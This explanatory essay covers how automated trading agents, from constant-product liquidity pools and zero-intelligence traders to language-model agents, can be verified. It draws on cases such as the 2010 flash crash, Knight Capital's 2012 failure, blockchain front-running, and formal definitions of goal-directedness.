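# Verifiable AI agents that trade and allocate liquidity

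## Markets, liquidity and the kinds of program that trade

A trading agent is a program that chooses and places trades, or moves capital between investments, without a person approving each action. The person or firm whose money it manages is its principal. Programs have traded for decades, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Trading* (2019) cites an estimate that algorithms accounted for about 75% of trading volume on United States stock exchanges. The fastest programs react to prices in fractions of a second, but *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes them as far simpler than the AI agents that developers now build. Many of the newer agents run on large language models, which are trained on text and can read news, write code and operate other software. A principal can give such an agent a goal in one sentence and let it decide the trades. Verifying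 an agent means establishing facts about it, such as which program placed an order or whether a loss limit held, using stronger evidence than its operator's word.

### Order books and market makers

Most large exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and to sell, each with a price and a quantity. Suppose the best offer to buy ether (ETH), the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, is $2,999 and the best offer to sell is $3,001. The $2 gap is the spread. Anyone who buys one ETH and immediately sells it loses $2, the cost of not waiting for a better offer. A buyer who wants more ETH than the best offer contains must pay a higher price for the rest, so a large buy order pushes the price up. Liquidity is how easily an asset can be traded without moving its price much.

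A market maker provides liquidity by continuously offering both to buy and to sell. One who buys at $2,999 and sells at $3,001 earns $2 on each pair of trades for as long as the price stays put. The danger is a customer who knows more. If news lifts ETH to $3,020 and a quick trader buys at $3,001 before the market maker can withdraw the offer, the market maker is $19 worse off. The standard theory, as Sadeghi, Liu and colleagues summarise it in *Not All LPs Are Equal* (2026), is that liquidity providers earn the spread from uninformed traders and lose to better-informed ones. The spread has to be wide enough for the gains to cover the losses. (Market makers also shift their quotes to keep their stock of the asset from growing too large.)

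Capital allocation is the separate job of deciding how much money goes where. *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines portfolio construction as turning trading signals into allocations of capital under limits on risk and concentration. A program that divides money among places where it can earn trading fees both allocates capital and provides liquidity.

### The constant-product pool

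An automated market maker is a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold assets. It buys and sells from a pool of deposits at prices set by a formula rather than a person. Anyone can deposit. Depositors share the trading fees in proportion to their stakes and can withdraw at any time, though usually in a different mix of assets from the one they put in. Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues note in *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing* (2022) that the contract behind version 2 of Uniswap, a widely used exchange of this kind, has fewer than a thousand lines of public code, and that not even its creators can change it after release.

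Uniswap v2 uses the constant-product formula:

x × y = k

Here x is the pool's stock of one asset, y is its stock of the other, and k is their product, which trades leave unchanged. In a pool of 1,000 ETH and 3,000,000 USDC, a token that tracks the US dollar, k is 3 billion and the price of a very small trade is y/x, or 3,000 USDC per ETH. If a trader takes out 10 ETH, 990 remain, and the USDC side must rise to 3,030,303 to keep the product at 3 billion. Ignoring fees, the trader therefore pays about 30,303 USDC, or 3,030 per ETH, and the price of the next small trade is about 3,061. An order for 100 ETH would instead cost 333,333 USDC, or 3,333 per ETH, which is 11% above the starting price. The same order would move the price far less in a pool ten times as large, because a larger pool is more liquid.

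A fee of 0.3% of the payment raises the cost of 10 ETH to about 30,394 USDC, and depositors share the extra 91 USDC.

### Why depositors lose to better-informed traders

The formula doesn't use prices from other markets. When ETH rises on other exchanges, the pool keeps selling near its old price until somebody buys enough to move it. That buying is done by arbitrageurs, the pool's better-informed customers, who profit from price gaps between markets.

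If ETH jumps from 3,000 to 6,000 USDC, arbitrageurs profit by buying ETH from the pool until the pool's price also reaches 6,000. The pool then holds about 707 ETH and 4,242,641 USDC, worth 8,485,281 USDC in total. If depositors had kept the original 1,000 ETH and 3,000,000 USDC, their holdings would be worth 9,000,000 USDC, so before fees they have lost 514,719 USDC, or 5.7%, relative to not depositing. The arbitrageurs gain that amount because they bought 293 ETH from the pool at an average of about 4,243 USDC and can sell each one for 6,000.

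*Constant Power Root Market Makers* (2022) gives the shortfall as 2√α/(α + 1) − 1 when the price changes by a factor of α. The loss is 5.7% if the price halves or doubles, and 20% if it quadruples. Traders call this impermanent loss because it disappears if the price returns to its starting point.

The name "impermanent loss" is misleading, as a two-step example from Milionis and colleagues shows when scaled to the pool above. When ETH rises from 3,000 to 4,200 USDC, the pool sells about 155 ETH at an average of 3,550, below the market price of 4,200. When ETH falls back to 3,000, the pool buys the same amount back at 3,550, above the market price of 3,000. The pool ends with the 6,000,000 USDC it began with, so the impermanent loss is zero. But someone who made the same two trades at market prices would have finished with about 6,186,000 USDC. Comparing the pool with simply holding the assets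 misses this loss of about 186,000 USDC to depositors.

Loss-versus-rebalancing (LVR) measures a pool's loss against a benchmark portfolio that copies every change in the pool's ETH holdings but trades at the outside price. *Impermanent loss and Loss-vs-Rebalancing II* (Alexander, Lambert and Fritz, 2025) shows that LVR and impermanent loss are equal over a single price step but differ afterwards, because LVR adds up the loss at each step while impermanent loss depends only on the first and last prices.

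The size of LVR follows from a short argument. When the outside price moves from P to P + dP, the pool trades at an average of about P + dP/2, so it loses dP/2 on each unit. The number of units it trades is itself proportional to dP. The loss on each step is therefore proportional to (dP)², and squared price moves, added up over time, are what variance measures. In a constant-product pool the ETH holding is √(k/P), which changes by ½√k·P^(−3/2) per unit of price. Multiplying by half the variance of the price, ½σ²P², gives a loss of ¼σ²√(kP) per unit of time. The pool is worth 2√(kP), and dividing one by the other leaves

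LVR rate = σ²/8

as a fraction of the pool's value, where σ is volatility, the standard deviation of returns. At a volatility of 80% a year the rate is 0.64/8, or 8% a year. At 40% it is 2%. The derivation assumes that arbitrageurs trade continuously and pay no fees. In practice they do pay fees, and so take somewhat less.

Depositing pays if fees exceed loss-versus-rebalancing (LVR), but the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Milionis and colleagues found that in the Uniswap v2 pool for ETH and USDC, from August 2021 to July 2022, fees exceeded LVR by about 8% of the pool's value a year. Depositors still lost about 6% because the ETH in the pool fell in value.

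Versions 3 and 4 of Uniswap let depositors confine their money to a price range they choose. A deposit earns a larger share of the fees while the price is within its range and nothing while the price is outside it, and the LVR on each dollar grows as the range narrows. Some traders deposit just before a large trade and withdraw just after it, which takes fees from everyone who left their money in place. Sadeghi and colleagues, of Uniswap Labs and Columbia University, valued every trade in a set of busy pools from February to November 2025, using outside prices 15 seconds after each trade and including fees. Deposits in all five v2 pools made money, by 0.09% to 0.21% of the volume traded. Passive deposits, those not timed around trades, lost money in 14 of 17 v3 pools and 15 of 16 v4 pools. Many of the single-pool estimates are too noisy to exclude zero, and the sample leaves out small pools.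 Even so, a passive deposit in the newer pools looks like a poor default, and a person or program has to choose the pool, the range and when to withdraw.

### Four kinds of trading program

For anyone who wants to check a trading program, it matters most how much of its behaviour a person wrote down.

With a fixed rule, a person writes the action for each situation, such as leaving a pool if its fees fall below 5% a year. An auditor can read the rule and work out every trade in advance. The constant-product pool also follows a fixed rule. But fixed rules are rigid, and *Reinforcement Learning for Quantitative Trading* (2021) describes rule-based methods as generalising poorly and doing well only in certain market conditions.

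A supervised predictor is a model fitted to past examples whose outcomes are known. The person chooses what to forecast, supplies the data, and writes the rule that turns a forecast into an order. For example, a depositor might forecast next month's volatility and withdraw whenever σ²/8 exceeds the expected fees. The forecast may be opaque, but the rule is still readable. Much of the money is lost in going from forecast to trade, since a good forecast doesn't by itself make a trade profitable.

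Reinforcement learning removes that written step. The person specifies a reward (a numerical score), what the program observes and what actions it may take. Training by trial and error then produces a policy, which maps observations to actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Trading* trained models in this way to output positions directly, with commissions counted in the reward. *Concentrated Liquidity Provision* (Chionas, Kleitsikas and colleagues, 2026) trained a program to provide liquidity to a pool, with a reward of fees minus impermanent loss and transaction costs. The program observed, among other things, its holdings, the gap between the pool's price and the outside price, and the distance to the edges of its current range. From these it learned when to move its range and, in one version, how wide to make it. When the researchers added a penalty for straying from a target holding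 of ETH, the policy learned to choose wider ranges. The person therefore controls the behaviour through the reward, and finds out by testing what behaviour that reward produced.

A language-model agent gets an instruction in plain language and tools such as price feeds and the power to sign transactions. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, give the example of telling an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Hua and colleagues reserve the word "agentic" for systems that break a goal into smaller tasks, use outside tools, track their progress and adjust to feedback. Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, list an agent's parts as perception, memory, reasoning and execution. Their core sample includes only systems that issue tradable actions whose results are measured, a test under which a model that only predicts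 prices is not an agent.

Researchers already compare programs in roughly these categories. *F²Agent* (2026), for example, tests its own system against four fixed rules, two price predictors, two reinforcement-learning policies and eight language models or language-model agents. In practice, one system can combine several kinds. In some of the systems that Hua and colleagues survey, a language model writes a strategy as code, which then runs as a fixed rule. In others, the model's assessments go to a conventional optimiser that sets the final amounts. The component that makes the final decision determines what a checker can read in advance.

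### One million dollars in two pools

Suppose a principal gives a language-model agent $1 million and a mandate, meaning an objective and limits. The agent must maximise the return by dividing the money between two pools, and it must never let the account fall more than 10% below its previous peak. Traders call a fall from the peak a drawdown. The first pool is the constant-product pool of ETH and USDC, and the second pairs two tokens that both track the dollar. The agent can read prices and pool data, and it can deposit, withdraw and swap. This is a natural setting for such agents. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) argues that most of what agents do on blockchains comes down to exchange, lending against collateral and accounting in dollar-like tokens.

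Suppose the ETH pool pays 12% a year in fees and the dollar pool pays 3%. The dollar pool loses almost nothing to arbitrage as long as both its tokens hold their value, so it nets about 3%. At 80% volatility, the ETH pool loses 8% to arbitrage and nets 4%, which makes it slightly better on this measure. At 100% volatility, it loses 12.5% and nets -0.5%, which makes it worse. An agent that compares only the advertised fees would stay in the ETH pool in both cases.

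The 10% cap makes the choice harder. The value of a constant-product deposit moves with the square root of the price, so with all the money in the ETH pool, a 19% fall in ETH takes the account down 10%, before fees. That fall is smaller than a typical monthly move, which is about 23% at 80% annual volatility. With half the money in each pool, ETH would have to fall 36% to reach the cap. The mandate does not specify how much return to give up for that extra room, over what period to measure the return, or whether to count the gain from a rise in ETH itself, so the agent has to decide. Hadfield and Koh compare such gaps to those in contracts, which can never provide for every case.

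### Five things "verifiable" can mean

Someone who calls this agent verifiable could mean any of five things, and evidence for one seldom settles another.

The claim may be about whom the agent acts for. A blockchain account is a string of characters with no name attached. The principal needs to know that the agent holding the $1 million answers only to them. A regulator or the trader on the other side may need to know whom to hold responsible.

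Users may not know which program ran. The host, who controls the computer running the agent, could swap in a cheaper model or make the trades by hand, and the deposits and withdrawals would look the same. Yu, Zhao and Sui encountered this problem in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), a study of AI-branded investment projects on blockchains. Of the ten projects they examined closely, four had public addresses that anyone could audit, and even for those four they could not establish whether software had initiated the trades or a person had signed them. Cryptographic proofs and specialised hardware can supply some of the missing evidence.

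It is easier to check whether the limits held, at least afterwards. With a complete list of the agent's accounts and a series of prices, anyone can recompute the value of the $1 million over time and see whether it ever fell more than 10% below its peak. But an agent with no working limit would also have a clean record after six calm months, so the record doesn't show that anything would have stopped a breach.

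The agent's goal is even harder to determine, because the same trades fit many goals. If it moves $400,000 from the ETH pool to the dollar pool in a volatile week, it may be maximising the return, avoiding a breach of the cap however much that lowers the return, or copying what other traders did that morning. Hadfield and Koh think that AI agents do optimise but that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". An observer can tell the goals apart only in situations where they would lead to different trades.

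Last, "verifiable" may refer to how well the agent performs, which an accurate account balance alone cannot show. If ETH rises 44% in a year, an untouched deposit in the ETH pool gains 20% before fees, so an agent that reports a 20% return from that pool may have added nothing. In the Uniswap v2 data that Milionis and colleagues analysed, movements in the price of ETH accounted for 99.991% of the variance in depositors' profits. They calculate that researchers studying what drives the remainder, fees minus arbitrage losses, would need more than 11,000 times as much data for the same precision if they did not first remove those price movements. In the benchmarks that Hua and colleagues reviewed, strong general ability or forecasting skill did not reliably carry over to trading in live markets, so a model's results on other tests are not a substitute for trading data.

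## Automated traders before language models

Researchers had tested trading programs in laboratory markets for about thirty years before language models could trade. These markets are unusually easy to check because the experimenter sets each trader's price limit. The usual design comes from the economist Vernon Smith. Foresight's *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems*, a review for the British government, takes his 1962 experiments as its starting point. Smith privately told each buyer the most they could pay for a unit of a worthless good, and each seller the least they could accept. Anyone could announce or accept a bid or an offer at any time. Economists call this a continuous double auction, and almost every major exchange uses a version of it. If a buyer with a limit of $1.50 and a seller with a limit of $0.20 trade at $1.00, the buyer earns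 $0.50 and the seller $0.80.

The experimenter knows all the limits and can therefore calculate the largest total the traders could have earned. Allocative efficiency is the share of that total the traders earned. Smith's traders, mostly inexperienced students, typically came close to 100% after one or two rounds.

### Traders that bid at random

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, tested whether this efficiency depends on the traders' intelligence by replacing people with programs that bid at random. They ran two versions of the programs in five markets, with human traders for comparison. In one version, programs drew prices from the whole permitted range. In the other, buyers never bid above their limits and sellers never asked for less than theirs. Neither version learned anything or tried to make a profit. Prices among the unlimited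 programs were random. Adding the budget limit alone raised efficiency close to 100%, about the same as with human traders.

A small example shows how random bids can do so well. Suppose three buyers would pay up to $10, $8 and $5, and three sellers need at least $2, $4 and $7. The total gain is largest, at $12, when the $10 and $8 buyers trade with the $2 and $4 sellers. With random prices, the $5 buyer might buy from the $2 seller, and the $10 buyer might end up with the $7 seller. But even if all six traders find a partner, the total gain is $10 ($23 minus $13), or 83% of the maximum. The budget limit rules out any trade in which the seller needs more than the buyer would pay, and the price of a trade only determines how the two sides split the gain.

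It is less clear how far the result generalises. Dave Cliff, a computer scientist and co-author of the Foresight review, showed in 1997 that it depends on the pattern of supply and demand. In other ordinary markets, the random traders settle on the wrong prices and waste much of the possible gain. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reproduces the original numbers, but finds that they depend crucially on a previously unnoticed detail of the market's rules. The experiment therefore establishes that an efficient market is poor evidence of intelligent traders, but not that intelligence is useless in markets.

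The traders' ability was easier to see in how they divided the profits. Gode and Sunder compared each trader's profit with what it would have earned if every trade had happened at the equilibrium price, where supply equals demand. On this measure they could tell people from random programs, even though the two groups were about equally efficient. Sunder (2023) concludes more generally, in *The importance of structural rationality*, that some market outcomes are sensitive to traders' intelligence and others are not. Nobody can repeat the efficiency calculation for a real market in ETH, because an exchange's records contain bids and trades but not the prices people would have been willing to accept.

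### The program that waited

In March 1990 the Santa Fe Institute began a series of tournaments for trading programs, with $10,000 in prize money. Miller, Palmer and Rust report that prices typically converged to equilibrium and that the markets were nearly 100% efficient, even though the programs were very different. *Characterizing effective trading strategies* (Rust, Miller and Palmer, 1994) compared 30 of the entries and found that a simple rule of thumb did far better than programs that made statistical predictions of future prices.

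The winning program, by Todd Kaplan, did nothing for most of the session. It acted only when the gap between the best bid and the best offer became small, the best offer fell below the lowest price of the previous round, or time was running out. It then took the best price available if the trade earned more than a preset minimum.

Waiting worked because other programs did the bargaining that brought bids and offers together. Foresight's reviewers call the strategy parasitic and point out that if everyone adopts it, all the traders wait for someone else to bid, nothing happens until the clock has nearly run out, and the final burst of trading doesn't find the equilibrium price. Anyone can read the whole strategy in a minute, but its profit depends on who else is in the market. A good record against one set of competitors may therefore be a poor guide to results against the next, particularly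 if the record attracts imitators.

### Programs against people

*Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction* (Das, Hanson and colleagues, 2001) describes the first experiments in which people and programs traded in the same market. Earlier experiments had used only people or only programs. At IBM, people traded through desktop computers connected to a central exchange, and programs sent orders to the same exchange.

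The programs used extended versions of two known strategies. Cliff designed the first, which sets a profit margin and adjusts it as the market moves. A seller with a limit of $2.00 and a margin of 10% asks for $2.20, and lowers the margin if it is missing trades. The second uses recent bids and offers to estimate the chance that someone will accept each possible price. It then picks the price that maximizes that chance multiplied by the profit.

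In the mixed market, the programs consistently earned significantly more than the people. Das and colleagues had not expected this, since each group had come close to perfect efficiency when trading among its own kind. They were also surprised that trading stayed far from equilibrium, because earlier markets of only people or only programs had converged reliably.

Later work suggests that the programs won mainly because they were fast. The Foresight reviewers ran experiments in which orders reached the traders gradually instead of all at once, and the programs' advantage was less clear. When the reviewers slowed the programs to human speed, the market behaved differently again, but they had too little data to be confident about how. *Interaction of Human and Artificial Agents on Double Auction Markets* reports that adding programs did not necessarily make a market more efficient, but people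 traded more efficiently when they knew programs were present.

Rankings of the programs themselves have not held up well either. In *Human-Agent Auction Interactions*, De Luca and Cliff repeated the IBM design with a newer strategy called Adaptive-Aggressive and found that it dominated. Cliff later analysed more than 3.4 million simulated sessions in *Exhaustive Testing of Trader-agents in Realistically Dynamic Continuous Double Auction Markets* and found that simpler strategies routinely beat Adaptive-Aggressive when supply and demand kept changing.

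### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies lost about 1,000 points within minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as fast. No news explained it. The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in the CFTC and SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. (A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reprints the summary.)

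Worries about European government debt had unsettled the market since the start of the day. By 2:30 p.m. Eastern time, standing offers to buy the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which officials identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned.

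The company left the selling to a program instructed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of similar size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that did consider price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell rapidly and hold little, were probably the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, while the price fell by about 3%. The selling program responded to the extra volume by selling faster.

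With few other buyers left, the fast traders began trading contracts back and forth with each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The 9% rule called for the program to sell about 2,430 more contracts in response to that volume, 12 times what the fast traders had just absorbed. The program used volume to gauge how much the market could absorb, but this volume came largely from traders reselling the same contracts. Offers to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7% in about 15 seconds.

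At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still place and cancel orders during the pause, and buyers returned. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to rise. The selling program continued until about 2:51, even as prices rose.

The disruption was worse in the share market. Arbitrageurs had spread the fall there by buying cheap E-mini contracts and selling the matching shares. Many firms that normally supplied liquidity in shares had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move, so that staff could check for bad data or unexpected risk. Pausing was sensible for each firm, but so many paused or withdrew that some shares had almost no buyers. Orders to sell at any price were then matched with placeholder bids that market makers never expected to honour, some as low as one cent.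 Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent and recovered to $39.51 within four minutes. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. The exchanges cancelled those trades that evening.

The crash could have happened without any program malfunctioning. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues tested this in *The Flash Crash*, using confidential records that identify the account behind every E-mini trade, more than 15,000 accounts in all. They used the three previous days to pick out intermediaries, accounts that bought and sold all day but kept their holdings small, and labelled the 16 most active ones High Frequency Traders. On the day of the crash, the relationship between these traders' holdings and price movements was the same as before. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts,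 either during the crash or on the previous days. All the intermediaries together never held more than 6,000, while the sale was for 75,000. Keeping holdings this small is harmless on most days, but it left these traders unable to absorb a sale of that size.

The regulators had unusually complete records and the power to interview the firms, but the cause of the crash is still in dispute. In 2015 the US government alleged that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had contributed to it by spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before they are filled. Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing, but that doesn't settle whether it caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the order book by the millisecond and found little or no relationship between orders as far from the market price as Sarao's and later price movements.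 They think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, and find the regulators' explanation consistent with the data. But they can't rule out that other programs were reacting to such orders, because outside analysts don't have those programs' specifications. They also found that reports of trades in a major index fund started arriving late at about the moment the crash began, but they couldn't tell whether the delay helped to drive liquidity providers away or merely resulted from the frantic trading.

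I find the regulators' account the most plausible of these, though one event that nobody can rerun will not prove it.

 

### Knight Capital's forgotten code

The failure at Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 is much better understood because it happened inside one firm whose code investigators could examine. Knight, a broker, handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) gives the agency's findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

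One of Knight's programs took in large "parent" orders and sent them to the market as smaller "child" orders. It once used a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program, so Power Peg could no longer detect when a parent order was complete and stop. Knight did not test whether Power Peg still worked after the change.

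In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme aimed at small investors. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On that server, the flag started Power Peg instead of the new code.

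When the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on 1 August, the eighth server began receiving orders with the flag and sent child orders for them without stopping. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million.

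From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Knight's unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million position limit, but no code connected that limit to the program that sent the orders. The firm's main risk monitor displayed positions only after the trades had happened, didn't show the limits beside them, and relied on a person to notice problems. The agent with $1 million in two pools would have a similar problem if its 10% drawdown cap existed only as a sentence in its instructions.

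The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the servers could have prevented the event. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what SEC (2013) announced as its first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access. Investigators traced the loss to one server, a reused flag and a change made seven years earlier. All of this evidence existed before the market opened, but Knight had never considered in its reviews what would happen if this program malfunctioned.

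### Bots that bid for their place in line

Blockchains make far more of the trading record public than ordinary exchanges do. They also let programs compete over the order in which transactions take effect, which is less visible on an ordinary exchange. On Ethereum, transactions traditionally waited in a public queue, and whoever assembled the next block of transactions usually put those offering the highest fees first.

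An arbitrageur's profit depends heavily on the order of transactions. Suppose ETH rises by 5% on other exchanges, to 3,150 USDC. The first arbitrageur to reach the pool of 1,000 ETH and 3,000,000 USDC can buy about 24 ETH and make about 1,830 USDC before fees. That trade corrects the pool's price and leaves no profit for the second arbitrageur. Each would therefore pay a fee of up to 1,830 USDC to go first, so most of the profit can go to whoever assembles the block.

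In *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019), Daian and colleagues documented bots repeatedly raising their bids against one another in these contests. They named the contests priority gas auctions, after gas, Ethereum's unit for the computation that users pay for. They also saw that such profits could endanger the blockchain itself. Miners, who assembled blocks at the time, could take the profits directly by choosing the order of transactions, and a large enough profit could make it worthwhile to rewrite recent blocks.

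The same control over order lets a bot exploit an ordinary trade that is still in the queue. Suppose a customer is about to buy 10 ETH from the pool, which would cost about 30,303 USDC without fees. If a bot buys 10 ETH first, the price rises and the customer pays about 30,921 USDC. The bot then sells its 10 ETH back to the pool for 30,921 USDC, making 618 USDC before fees, which is exactly what the customer overpaid. A customer can limit the damage by setting a maximum price, and any agent that swaps tokens needs to do so.

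The public record is incomplete because a finished block contains the winning transaction but not the lower bids that a bot replaced. To see the bidding, Daian and colleagues had to record the queue of pending transactions as it changed. Much of this competition has since moved into private channels that outsiders can't watch.

### Programs that move deposits between pools

The closest precedent for the agent with $1 million is the yield aggregator, a smart contract that pools deposits and moves them among lending and trading services in search of a better return. Yield aggregators have run on Ethereum since about 2020, and many follow rules that anyone can read.

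A readable rule can still go wrong, because moving the money changes the return. With the ETH pool netting 4% and the dollar pool 3%, as before, a program that always moves to the higher rate would put its whole $1 million into the ETH pool. If trading volume stayed the same, the pool's $720,000 in yearly fees would be spread over $7 million instead of $6 million, and the return after arbitrage losses would fall to 2.3%. The dollar pool would then have the higher rate, so the program would move back, the ETH pool would return to 4%, and the cycle would repeat. The program would pay transaction costs on every move.

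A program that allowed for its own deposit's effect on the ETH pool's rate would put only about $267,000 into that pool, assuming that the dollar pool is too large for the deposit to affect its rate. The calculation fails if other programs enter the ETH pool too. If ten programs each deposited $1 million there together, fees would fall to 4.5% and each program would lose 3.5% a year. An auditor examining any one of them would find that it had followed its published rule exactly.

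## What it means for a trading system to pursue a goal

A program that always moves its deposit to the pool with the higher rate seems to be trying to earn a return, but it is just as accurate to say that it follows a rule somebody wrote. The choice of description matters to anyone checking the program because a goal, unlike a list of past trades, can be used to predict how it will behave in markets where it has never traded. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed many definitions of pursuing a goal, and three related ones are clear enough to try out on trading systems.

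### Three definitions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that an observer is justified in attributing goals to a system whenever doing so helps to predict its behaviour. He called this way of predicting the intentional stance. The observer assumes that the system has certain goals and beliefs, works out what it would then make sense for the system to do, and predicts that. Nothing inside the system has to correspond to the goal. Other philosophers disagree and hold that a system has a goal only if it contains some representation of it. This dispute motivated *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026), which looks for goals inside a language model. Dennett's account also does not specify how much attributing a goal has to improve prediction, or which other method of prediction it has to outperform.

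*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that blocks a pipe because it happens to be exactly the right size is not an agent under this definition. An observer could predict the blockage by supposing that the rock wants to stop the water, but the rock would not adapt to a wider pipe.

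Their example is a mouse standing between two squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, but ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way on a quarter of its moves. Setting off to the right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If an experimenter then puts the cheese mostly on the left and gives the mouse enough trials to notice, a mouse that wants cheese will start going left. The experimenter can also test whether the mouse values its position for its own sake by making its chance of getting cheese independent of where it goes. If the mouse then stops adjusting to how slippery the ice is, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

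MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number: how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than chance does. They express the goal as a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. For a single decision, they then imagine systems that pursue this goal with varying competence, each choosing an action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes nearly certain. The score uses whichever β predicts the real system best:

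score = average of ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1 / number of possible actions)

Suppose a market maker repeatedly chooses between two quotes whose expected profits differ by $1, and picks the better one 90% of the time. The best-fitting β is ln 9, about 2.2 per dollar, which gives the better quote a probability of 0.9. The average log probability of its choices is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325. Choosing at random would give ln 0.5 = −0.693. The score is the difference, about 0.37 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) per decision. Always picking the better quote would score 0.69, the maximum for two options, and picking it 80% of the time would score 0.19.

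MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as an amount of evidence, which accumulates over decisions. Ten decisions at 0.37 nats each favour the goal over coin-flipping by about 40 to 1.

A market maker that picks the worse quote 90% of the time also scores 0.37, because losing that reliably isn't due to chance either. A system scores zero for any outcome it can't affect. For example, an agent with $1 million can't move the world price of ETH, so it scores zero for seeking a higher price, no matter how much it would gain from one.

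Easy targets also produce low scores. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues scored programs that navigated optimally to a goal region. The score was 37.8 when the region was one square long and between 16.8 and 21.4 when it was longer, because more of the possible programs would have done well anyway. For the same reason, a clean drawdown record from a calm period is weak evidence that an agent was trying to limit its losses.

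### A pool, a random trader and an inventory rule

The definitions give very different answers for the constant-product pool. Its depositors want fees to exceed arbitrage losses, but that goal predicts the pool's prices badly. A profit-seeking pool would raise its price as soon as ETH rose elsewhere, whereas the real pool's price stays the same until arbitrageurs trade with it. The goal of keeping x × y constant predicts the prices much better. Ignoring fees, only one price per order keeps the product unchanged, and the pool always charges that price, so it gets the maximum score for this goal. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, though, the pool is no more an agent than the rock is, because its formula would stay the same even if its trades had different consequences.

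Dennett's test is hard to apply here. We can predict the pool's behavior perfectly by supposing that it wants a constant product, but the formula itself predicts it just as well and is no harder to use. The numerical score doesn't reflect this because it compares the goal's predictions only with chance.

A zero-intelligence trader that bids at random over the whole price range scores zero for every goal. If a budget limit confines a buyer's random bids to the lower half of the range, the buyer scores 0.69 for the goal of avoiding losses, even though the experimenter imposed the limit and the buyer would never adapt.

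An inventory rule for market makers is a harder case, because its inventors derived it from a goal. Avellaneda and Stoikov (2008), in *High-frequency trading in a limit order book*, asked how a market maker should quote if it wants a profit by the end of a session but dislikes risk. A market maker that has bought more than it has sold holds an inventory, which loses value if the price falls. The rule first calculates a reservation price, the market maker's private valuation of one more or one fewer unit:

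r = s − qγσ²(T − t)

Here s is the mid-price, halfway between the best bid and the best offer, and q is the inventory, which is negative if the market maker has sold more than it owned. The parameter γ is the market maker's aversion to risk, σ is volatility in dollars, and T − t is the time left in the session.

The formula follows from the cost of bearing risk. Under Avellaneda and Stoikov's utility function, holding q units until the end is as bad as paying ½γσ²(T − t)q². Buying one more unit raises that cost by ½γσ²(T − t)(2q + 1), and selling one lowers it by ½γσ²(T − t)(2q − 1). The reservation price is below the mid-price by the average of these two amounts, qγσ²(T − t).

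In their simulated market the mid-price starts at $100, with σ = 2, γ = 0.1 and a session of length 1. A market maker holding three units at the start has a reservation price of $98.80. The rule centres its quotes on that price, with a bid of about $97.95 and an offer of about $99.65. The offer is below the mid-price, so it attracts buyers and the inventory shrinks.

In 1,000 simulated sessions, the rule earned $65.0 on average, slightly less than the $68.4 earned by a market maker that always centred its quotes on the mid-price. But the standard deviation of its profit was about half as large (6.6 against 12.7). The rule was pursuing a goal other than profit alone, so an observer who tested it only for profit would wrongly conclude that it pursued its goal less well than the simpler strategy.

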